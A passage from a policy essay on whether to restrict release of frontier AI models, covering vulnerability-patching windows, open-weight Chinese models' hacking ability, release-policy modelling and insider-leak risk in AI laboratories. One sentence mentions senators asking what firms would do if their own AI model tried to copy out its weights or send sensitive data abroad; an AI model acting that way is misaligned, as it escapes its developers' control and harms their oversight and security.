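The backlog was much larger by 2 November, when Anthropic's public tally (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities in 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12 per cent. They had already patched at least 75 by late May, so they patched at most about 100 a month after that. At this rate, they would patch about 300 more during three more months of exclusive access, and would need more than three and a half years to patch all 4,458 outstanding flaws. Anthropic misses some patches, so the true pace is probably higher. But its models had also flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376.

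Organisations that fix their own code work much faster. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A single value of μ therefore can't describe both a bank with a security team and a volunteer who maintains a library. A developer can give more defenders access during the window. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, but wider access does little for maintainers who already have more reports than they can read.

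A patch also protects nobody until users install it, and publishing one can help attackers, who can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender-first window therefore has to last long enough for developers to write fixes and for users to install them.

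Meanwhile, Chinese developers were catching up. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the browser-attack test, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 was not an adequate substitute for anyone who needed a finished attack. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that month and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

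Moonshot therefore needed about four months to match Mythos 5 on these tests, and anyone with the hardware could download an equivalent model a month later. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the window that opened in April lasted seven months at most. In that time, Mozilla and other large organisations fixed many flaws, but most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in free software were still unfixed when the window ended.

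### Four release policies compared

Commey also compares four policies across the whole range of benefits and harms: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate release of open weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms, discounted over time. With the baseline values, all the scores are negative, so the best policy is the one with the score closest to zero.

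Because the baseline values are guesses, Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including how fast each side finds substitutes, how much opportunists misuse the model and how much defenders gain from it.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of the 2,048 settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
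| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages count settings, and nobody knows which settings resemble the world, so the table does not show a 43.6 per cent chance that publishing with safeguards is right. The results also depend heavily on the limits Commey set for each input. Controlled access is best in only 7.7 per cent of settings with narrower limits, but in 32.3 per cent with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. In the main comparison, Commey also assumes that general benefits, such as privacy and competition, are always greater under open weights than under controlled access, though the size of the difference varies.

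At the baseline, a window of 1.72 years is narrowly the best policy. That length is close to Commey's two-year maximum, so it is weak evidence of how long a real window should be. In 118 of the 642 settings where a window is best, its advantage over the next-best policy is negligible.

In this model, the share of settings that favour controlled access falls from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent as the adversary's speed relative to defenders goes from the slowest quarter of the range to the fastest. The share rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent as misuse by opportunists goes from the lowest quarter to the highest. Opportunistic misuse is a safety reason for restriction, unrelated to China. The case for controlled access in this model therefore depends more on how many people would misuse an AI system than on how quickly a rival state would obtain another, although different ranges could change the proportions.

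### When the rival already has a substitute

Once a hostile state has an adequate substitute, its gain from a release no longer counts in Commey's comparison (see the first section), so a restriction needs another justification. The obvious one is preventing misuse by people with few resources. They can't train a model or steal one, so release may give them a capability they would otherwise have lacked for years. Safeguards help here even though experts can remove them, because casual users often won't bother.

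This justification also weakens when a rival publishes a comparable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). From November 2026, a criminal who could rent the necessary chips could get these hacking abilities even if an American developer withheld a model that had them.

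Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that any fixed capability eventually spreads, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping that capability from every terrorist would require controls that became more intrusive and less effective over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

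Toner nevertheless thinks short delays are valuable. Toner calls the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies improve their security. Toner would lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, and by forecasting them earlier so that preparation can begin sooner. UK AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

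On this view, the value of a delay depends on what people do during it. If they fix nothing, a seven-month delay only postpones the harm by seven months. But if maintainers repair a flaw in that time, no later attacker can use it, not even a state with a better model. This is the best-supported reason to think a few months matter. It favours giving defenders early access over withholding a model from everyone, and it applies to both Chinese intelligence services and ordinary criminals.

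### Whether a short lead can be decisive

Toner limits this argument to misuse by terrorists and criminals. Between rival states, what matters is often who is ahead, and a state that is always seven months behind may be at a disadvantage throughout the competition. The boldest argument for withholding models from China is that a brief lead at the right moment could decide the competition permanently.

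Many arguments for restricting release rely on a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a technological lead sufficient for complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that the usual argument has several premises, the first of which is that AI could give a superpower such an advantage. A reader who accepts that premise still needs reason to think that a lead of months would be enough and that withholding models would produce it. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites China's record in technology as a reason to doubt the idea.

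The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won’t be won by the best model* calls a lead of three to six months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. That is persuasive for drones or command systems, which an army has to buy, test and train people to use, but less so for hacking. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 needed only accounts, not new equipment. A short lead might matter a great deal if a confrontation over Taiwan came while only one side had a model that could break into power grids. But nobody can arrange for a crisis to come in those months, so this is a reason to want a lead at all times, which one delayed release cannot provide.

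The case for short leads is strongest for models that speed up AI research itself. Suppose that such a model makes researchers s times as productive. A rival that goes without it for L months loses

(s − 1) × L

months of progress, measured at its ordinary pace. At s = 1.2, a four-month delay costs the rival less than one month of progress. At s = 2 it costs four months, and at s = 5 it costs 16. The value of the same delay therefore rises steeply as models become better researchers. The relevant s is the advantage over whatever model the rival already has, and a rival that is short of chips gains less.

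Even a large speed-up would not necessarily make the American lead over China permanent. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, questions Amodei's suggestion that self-improving AI could lock in that lead. If China reached the same point four months later and then sped up in the same way, it would still be four months behind. But if ability doubled every month, the time-horizon formula in the previous section implies that the leader could handle tasks 16 times as long as the follower's, compared with twice as long at the recent pace. Once progress slowed, perhaps because chips or electricity ran short, the follower would catch up, unless the leader had used its lead to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

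Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives a more modest reason for wanting a lead, arguing that the period around superintelligence will be dangerous and that only a healthy lead leaves a margin for error. A developer four months ahead can stop for six weeks to improve its security, as Anthropic decided to do in November 2026, and still be in front. But an American company also competes with other American companies, and keeping models from China does not lengthen its lead over them.

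A lead might also compound without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes how an early lead in AGI could become lasting dominance that reinforces itself. It models a leader and a follower that differ in AI capability, economic use of AI and computing infrastructure. In one mechanism it describes, wide use of a model generates real-world data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more use. A country that wanted this kind of lead would have to get as many people as possible to use its models. Withholding them only from Chinese companies might do little to slow this process, but withholding them from everyone would slow it.

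## How many researchers in Western laboratories come from China

Many AI researchers in the United States come from China. In recent counts, more than a third of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree there. Some people conclude that withholding models from China is futile or self-defeating, because a laboratory that withholds a model from the public still shows it to its own staff. The counts cover researchers who publish papers, most of the evidence concerns the United States, and the laboratories publish almost nothing about where their staff come from.

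### Birth, citizenship and first degree

"Researchers from China" can mean people born there, people with Chinese citizenship or people who took their first degree there. Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video generator Sora, grew up in China, finished secondary school in Nanjing and then studied at Berkeley, according to Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*. Wang would count as Chinese by birth but American by first degree. Jing Li, who also worked on Sora, would count as Chinese by first degree, having studied physics at Peking University before taking a doctorate at MIT. A count of Chinese nationals would exclude anyone with either history who had become an American citizen.

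Most studies identify where researchers come from by their first degree, which researchers usually list on their public profiles. US export law uses citizenship instead. As Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. None of the main studies of AI researchers counts them by citizenship. Simon (2026) notes in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that many scientists and engineers of Chinese origin are now US citizens, so the number of China-educated researchers in America is probably well above the number who are Chinese nationals.

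Writers often confuse the three measures. Even the best-known study, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), refers to "foreign nationals" when its data show only where people took their first degree.

### Authors at the leading conference

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, took random samples of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022 and looked up every author's education and employer. NeurIPS is one of the most selective AI conferences and accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. The samples included 675 authors in 2019 and 867 in 2022. Between those years, the share of authors educated in China rose from 29 to 47 per cent, while the share educated in the US fell from 20 to 18 per cent.

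Among authors at American institutions, 38 per cent were China-educated in 2022 and 37 per cent were US-educated, according to ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* That one-point difference amounts to about four people, far too few to show that either group was larger. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole sample, and more for smaller groups within it. The usual formula for the margin is

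m = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share and n is the number of independent observations. With p at one half, the 186 papers in the 2022 sample give a margin of about 7 points, while 867 independent authors would give about 3. The larger figure is the safer one, because co-authors often come from the same university.

Two studies have since repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2025. In 2026, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner runs, published a different kind of study in 2023, *Voices of Innovation*, which covers only researchers based in the United States.

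| Study | Sample | Test of origin | China's share of the whole sample | China's share of those at US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 data | 675 authors | First degree | 29% | 27% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 data | 867 authors | First degree | 47% | 38% |
| The Economist, 2025 data | Almost 4,000 authors | First degree | 51% | About 35% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 data | More than 10,000 authors | First degree | 57% | Up 4 points since 2022 |
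| CSET, 2010–2021 data | 217 leading US-based researchers | Birth or education abroad | Not applicable | 23% |

The two 2025 studies probably differ because of how they sampled NeurIPS authors. The Economist's sample was random, while Carnegie's included only people whose full career histories were available. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), researchers enter those histories themselves on OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for submissions. Company researchers may be less likely to fill them in. Universities take the top three places in Carnegie's ranking of institutions, whereas another count of the same conference's authors, reported by the news site KrASIA, put Google second.

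The studies also disagree about the trend at American institutions. Compared with MacroPolo's 38 per cent for 2022, The Economist's figure suggests a slight fall in the China-educated share, while Carnegie reports a rise. A reasonable estimate is between a third and two-fifths, but it is unclear whether the share is rising or falling.

China's share was smaller in the most selective group. MacroPolo also looked up every author, rather than a sample, whose paper NeurIPS chose for an oral presentation, about the top 2 per cent of the field. Of these, 26 per cent were China-educated in 2022, up from 10 per cent in 2019, and 28 per cent were US-educated, down from 35 per cent.

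All the NeurIPS figures may overstate China's contribution to the research that matters most for frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted, and that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. The counts also include graduate students, who may never have worked for an AI company.

A CSET study published in 2023 found that at least 152 of 217 leading AI researchers in the United States, or 70 per cent, were "foreign-born or foreign-educated", a category that would include an American who took a doctorate at Oxford. People often misquote this figure as the share who were immigrants in 2023. CSET identified the 217 by merging three lists of 100 people, ranked by their publications, citations and h-index (which combines the two) between 2010 and 2021. Fifty of them came from China, 14 from India,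 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had worked mainly at universities, so the study describes an earlier generation than the one now building frontier models.

### Jensen Huang's "half"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. The most likely source is MacroPolo's finding that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 came from China, a figure others have also rounded up. Brookings, for example, reported it under the heading "Nearly one in two top AI researchers is from China".

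If Huang meant that half of the authors at a leading conference took their first degree in China, his claim was nearly right for 2022 and has been right since 2025. It is wrong if he meant that half of them work in China, since The Economist put that share at 37 per cent in 2025 and Carnegie put it at 41 per cent. The China-educated share is also lower among America's top researchers than among the world's.

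The claim might also refer to all AI researchers, a much larger group than conference authors. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Washington Post article. In the same data, China has more researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. But these figures count researchers by where they work, and 47 per cent of those in China are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many experienced researchers are Chinese by birth or citizenship.

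### Who stays, who returns and who never leaves

MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, and Carnegie put it at 41 per cent in 2025. Over the same years, the American share fell from 59 to 42 and then to 34 per cent. Carnegie's American figure for 2022 is 46.4 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, so the fall since 2022 is about 8 points from MacroPolo's figure or 12 from Carnegie's.

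China's rise has two causes: Chinese universities now educate more of the world's top researchers, and more of those researchers stay. Since few people educated elsewhere work in China, the share of all authors who work there is roughly

w ≈ o × r,

where o is the share of authors with a Chinese first degree and r is the fraction of those who work in China.

| Year | o | r | o × r | Reported share working in China |
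|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% | 11% |
| 2022 | 47% | 57% | 27% | 28% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% | 41% |

The two causes contributed about equally. If r had remained at 37 per cent, China's share in 2025 would have been about 21 per cent. If o had remained at 29 per cent, it would have been about 20 per cent.

The share of China-educated researchers who work or study in the United States fell from 56 per cent in 2019 to about 34 per cent in 2022 and about 22 per cent in 2025. The 2022 estimate combines shares reported by MacroPolo, and the 2025 estimate combines shares reported by The Economist. The number in the United States has still probably more than doubled, because NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Movement between the two countries still favours the United States, where Carnegie found 30 China-educated researchers for every US-educated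 researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

Most Chinese researchers who were already established in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 China-educated researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the whole group could be several points higher or lower. The sample also includes only people who arrived before the worst of the recent tensions.

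Most Chinese graduates in other sciences also stay in the United States. Simon cites National Science Foundation figures showing that 83 per cent of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Among earlier graduates, 85 to 95 per cent were still there after five years, so the rate may have fallen slightly.

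The few who return to China can matter a great deal. Of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

Returning to China has also become more common. Among China-educated NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had gone back rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Economist. Young researchers who had moved told the magazine they were drawn by jobs, interesting work and being near family. China's Qiming Plan offers some of them salaries above 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, along with research grants and help with housing. American policy has discouraged others from coming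 or staying. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays since 2018 and a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

A growing number of Chinese researchers never leave China. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. About a quarter had worked or studied in the United States, most of them for just one year. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

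DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can build strong models with mostly home-trained staff. But foreign experience was more common among its core researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers on record. The 80 authors with an American affiliation were also the most cited group. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. This is compatible with their having foreign experience, since someone can spend a year at a foreign laboratory without earning a degree.

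Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had been abroad ended up in China, which they see as a failure by the United States to keep the people it trains. But their sample came from a Chinese company's papers, so it was bound to consist mostly of people who had gone back or were about to. Sheehan and Zhuang give much better evidence of how often Chinese researchers leave, because they started with people in America. They found that only 10 per cent had left for China.

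The figures in "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* are best ignored. It appears on MacroPolo's archived site, although MacroPolo had announced that it would publish no new work there. It reports that 11 per cent of China-educated researchers remain in China and 72 per cent work in the United States, whereas Carnegie's figure for those remaining in China is 69 per cent. It also lists 4,622 authors for more than 9,000 papers, which is hardly possible when a typical NeurIPS paper has four or more authors. Just Security's article on vetting repeats some of these numbers.

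### Inside the companies

Little of this evidence comes from the laboratories that build frontier models. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants. Seven were born in China, according to a memo described in Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. The Economist reports that a longer leaked staff list described half the laboratory's researchers as being from China. These are the clearest figures for any leading American laboratory, but they cover a small group that Meta had just recruited at great expense, and other companies may be quite different.

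The Economist also examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half the China-educated share among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, but the two numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and management staff, who probably lower the percentage. The GPT-5 analysis also used a different test, which counted people with a Chinese master's degree but missed those born in China who studied only abroad.

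Visa records don't show how many researchers in Western laboratories come from China. Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025 for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, but that total covers every nationality and kind of job. Across all employers, people born in China made up 12 per cent of approved H-1B workers in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Simon. The records also leave out anyone who has become a permanent resident or citizen.

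Even a complete list of researchers' birthplaces would not show who can copy a model's weights or read its training methods. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 researchers still in America, of whom 40 were professors and 41 worked for companies, including Apple, Amazon and Tesla as well as AI developers. Within a laboratory, one employee might handle an unreleased model's weights while another with the same education works on a public product. The laboratories could count how many Chinese-born or Chinese-national employees have each kind of access, but they have not published such a count.

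A person's origin or career does not show where their loyalties lie. A researcher may return to China to look after a parent or stay in California for the salary. The studies record researchers' degrees and employers, and none included questions about allegiance.

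## Whether the make-up of the laboratories defeats the case for restriction

Opponents of restricting release draw three arguments from the number of Chinese researchers in American laboratories. The futility argument is that secrets reach China anyway, so withholding a model achieves nothing. The dependence argument is that restrictions aimed at China drive away the people who created the American lead. The framing argument is that AI research is the work of an international community and describing it as a contest between nations is a mistake.

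The three claims can lead to opposite policies, though people often conflate them. Someone who believed only that Chinese-born staff leak secrets might want to dismiss them, while someone who believed only that America depends on them would want to hire more.

### Two versions of the futility argument

The futility argument has three premises:

1. China already has, or will soon get, whatever an American laboratory keeps secret.
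2. No affordable security measure would change this.
3. Keeping a secret from everyone else is worthless once China has it.

Marc Andreessen gave one version of this argument in March 2024, when Vinod Khosla asked him whether he would open source the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if AI were like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI ought to have strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and buildings with armed guards. Instead, he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He thought spies could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night.

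This version of the argument rests on weak security and would be just as strong if every researcher were American-born. It was also partly a thought experiment. As Confino recounts, Andreessen followed it with a post that called every part of it absurd and argued against nationalising AI companies. He wanted to show where Khosla's comparison led, and offered no evidence of theft. Khosla agreed that security was too weak, but concluded instead that the government should provide and require protection for all state-of-the-art AI.

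A second version, from Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz, does depend on who works in the laboratories. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary of a recorded talk by their firm, a16z, says that secrecy could never have worked because OpenAI and Google employ so many Chinese nationals. It adds that closed models wall off American innovation while Chinese open models spread around the world.

Those may not be Horowitz's own words. Columbia Business School's account of what appears to be the same talk includes his argument against secrecy but does not mention Chinese staff. In that account, he said that even the Manhattan Project could not prevent espionage, that information now spreads instantly, and that America's adversaries are very good at surveillance. He argued that an open society competes best when everybody can work on the technology.

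The Manhattan Project gives some reason not to judge the risk of spying by nationality. Two of its best-known spies for the Soviet Union were Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

### The evidence about insiders

The most detailed public case concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files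 to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four related Chinese investment entities.

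Prosecutors had also shown that Ding applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, writing that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. The application shows that he wanted the state's support, but it doesn't show that the state had sent him. Such programmes can encourage theft without anyone ordering it, by rewarding people who bring technology home.

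The case shows that one employee could take a great many documents over almost a year. Any colleague with the same access could have used the same method, and people of any nationality might want to found a company. The files concerned AI chips and networking hardware, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026), so the case is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model's weights.

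Harris and Harris (2025) make much broader claims in *America's Superintelligence Project*, for which they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that other countries probably have too. They say China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese abroad, including some US citizens, through family and money. The ministry may begin by limiting a relative's health care or career, and can go as far as confiscating property or imprisoning relatives.

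Readers can't check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted. One former official said that Chinese students panicked during a power cut in Berkeley, supposedly because they would miss a compulsory check-in. The official's information traced back to a dormitory assistant, so the story is several steps removed from the students. It may be true, but it is weak evidence for a claim about how China controls people in AI laboratories.

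Some of the report's best evidence has nothing to do with China or anyone's origin. A former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that would have let any employee copy model weights off the company's servers undetected, and said that reports of such flaws went unaddressed for months. Harris and Harris also admit that they were hearing about confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. That information spread because people in Silicon Valley talk to their friends, without anyone having to threaten an employee's relatives in China.

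In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their letter, published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), relies on Ding's conviction, which was partly reversed four months after the letter, and on an April 2025 report whose findings match those of Harris and Harris. It is therefore better evidence of political concern than of additional spying. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* notes that the senators were concerned about employees' access as well as hacking.

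The senators' questions were still good. They asked how many people had access to each company's model weights, how many of those people were Chinese nationals, and whether the company closed any roles to Chinese nationals. Answers would fill the gap in the public record described in the previous section. The senators also asked what each company would do if one of its own AI models tried to copy out its weights or send sensitive information to China, a risk that screening staff by nationality would not address.

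At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, former officials warned that American agencies had not kept up with the threat to AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's spies would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the long focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has told security agencies to help protect AI but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum technology. The testimony supports spending more on counterintelligence, but it includes no estimate of how often employees of any origin pass on secrets.

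### Whether leaks make withholding pointless

The version of the argument based on Chinese nationals treats a leak as certain because the laboratories employ so many of them, but it includes no estimate of how likely any one of them is to leak. Being born in China is not evidence of disloyalty. Harris and Harris make a different claim, that a government can coerce loyal people whose parents it can reach. If they are right, the average risk is higher for people with close family in China, but having family there is still weak evidence about any particular person.

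Large numbers do matter, whoever the employees are. If n people can copy a secret and each has an independent chance p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that 1,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking. The chance of a leak that year is 63 per cent, even though almost everyone is trustworthy. A laboratory could respond by excluding a third of its staff because of where they come from, or by giving access to only 50 people. These made-up figures compare the two, first with everyone equally likely to leak and then with the excluded group three times as likely as the rest:

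| People with access | Chance of a leak if all are equally risky | Chance if one-third are three times as risky |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 63% | 81% |
| 667, after excluding that third | 49% | 49% |
| 50, in the original proportions | 5% | 8% |

Even if the suspicion about the group is justified, limiting access does far more to prevent leaks than excluding people by origin. Leaks are not independent in practice, since one bad security flaw can expose everything at once, but exclusion would not fix such a flaw.

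The futility argument is fairly convincing about research methods but much less so about model weights, which an open release would hand over. Harris and Harris write that two experts can convey an important algorithmic secret in ten minutes, and that such a secret might save billions of dollars. Guards cannot search a researcher's memory for it. But a model's weights are terabytes of data that somebody has to move out of a building or across a network, and a company can limit and monitor those transfers.

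A leak is also usually partial. One engineer's files may help a Chinese chip designer without giving anyone a working model, and weights stolen by an intelligence service do not automatically reach every Chinese company. If q is the chance that China will get the whole model anyway in the period that matters, and V is the value of denying it, withholding is still worth

(1 − q) × V.

If q is the probability that a withheld model leaks to China, withholding achieves nothing only if q is 1. But leaks weaken the case for restriction at lower values too, because they reduce its benefit without reducing the harm to everyone else. If q were 0.9, the value of denying China the model would have to be more than ten times that harm to justify withholding it.

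If China had everything, closed models would be secret only from groups such as American academics and small companies. Harris and Harris suggest that even the US government may already know less about OpenAI's advances than Beijing does.

Yet Chinese companies don't behave as though they had the weights. Four of them allegedly collected about 45 million answers from Anthropic's models, mostly through false accounts (see the earlier section on what a rival gains). A company with the weights could have generated those answers on its own chips. Chinese models also remained months behind. This doesn't rule out theft, since an intelligence service might keep stolen weights from commercial developers, but it counts against the idea that all of Chinese industry has access to nightly downloads.

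Harris and Harris almost completely accept the first premise of the futility argument as it applies to methods. They advise assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret American laboratories have today, but they call this "a bad reason to keep leaking" whatever the laboratories discover next. Past leaks make future ones inevitable only if security can't be improved, and a laboratory that leaves known flaws unfixed for months can still improve its security.

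The choice between better security and more openness then depends on how much security measures would hinder the laboratories. Harris and Harris expect strict monitoring to slow research and frustrate researchers, and they consider falling behind through excessive security as bad as falling behind through theft. Someone who thinks the measures would hinder the laboratories too much has a reason to prefer openness, but the number of Chinese nationals the laboratories employ adds very little to that reason.

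### Vetting by access instead of nationality

Companies can address the insider threat without excluding Chinese researchers by checking people according to the damage they could do. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers have used for decades. These plans set out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions, and cover physical security, information security, screening and training. AI laboratories would also need to log employees' exchanges with internal models, because a model can produce sensitive information that isn't stored in any file.

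The amount of vetting would depend on the job:

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no special access | Immigration status, and a search of government watch lists |
| Question unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking | A closer review of foreign contacts |
| Move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, based on the rules for government security clearances |

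A review of contacts would look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing ties with their officials or citizens, business interests and other signs that someone might pass technology on. It should find dealings like Ding's with Chinese start-ups, but those began after Google had hired him, so a single check at recruitment would have missed them.

The review would not treat everyone alike in practice. A researcher who visits parents in Nanjing every year would face more questions than one whose parents live in Denver, but could answer them and keep the job, which a nationality rule would not allow. The review would also cover an American-born employee with an undisclosed Chinese investor, whom a nationality rule would miss.

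Legal obstacles to vetting remain. In California, where most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a job applicant must disclose the investigation's scope, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company shouldn't show a possible spy its counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part and send the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum allows for this kind of help. But an honest researcher would find it hard to contest a mistake in a file they couldn't see.

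Under present law, vetting can't entirely replace nationality rules either. An employer needs a licence to give a Chinese national certain controlled technology, and arms export rules set a policy of refusing such licences. Just Security concludes that laboratories would probably have to keep Chinese nationals out of some tests designed to draw out weapons information. Those tests are a small part of a laboratory's work, and excluding people from them is far narrower than banning their access to frontier models.

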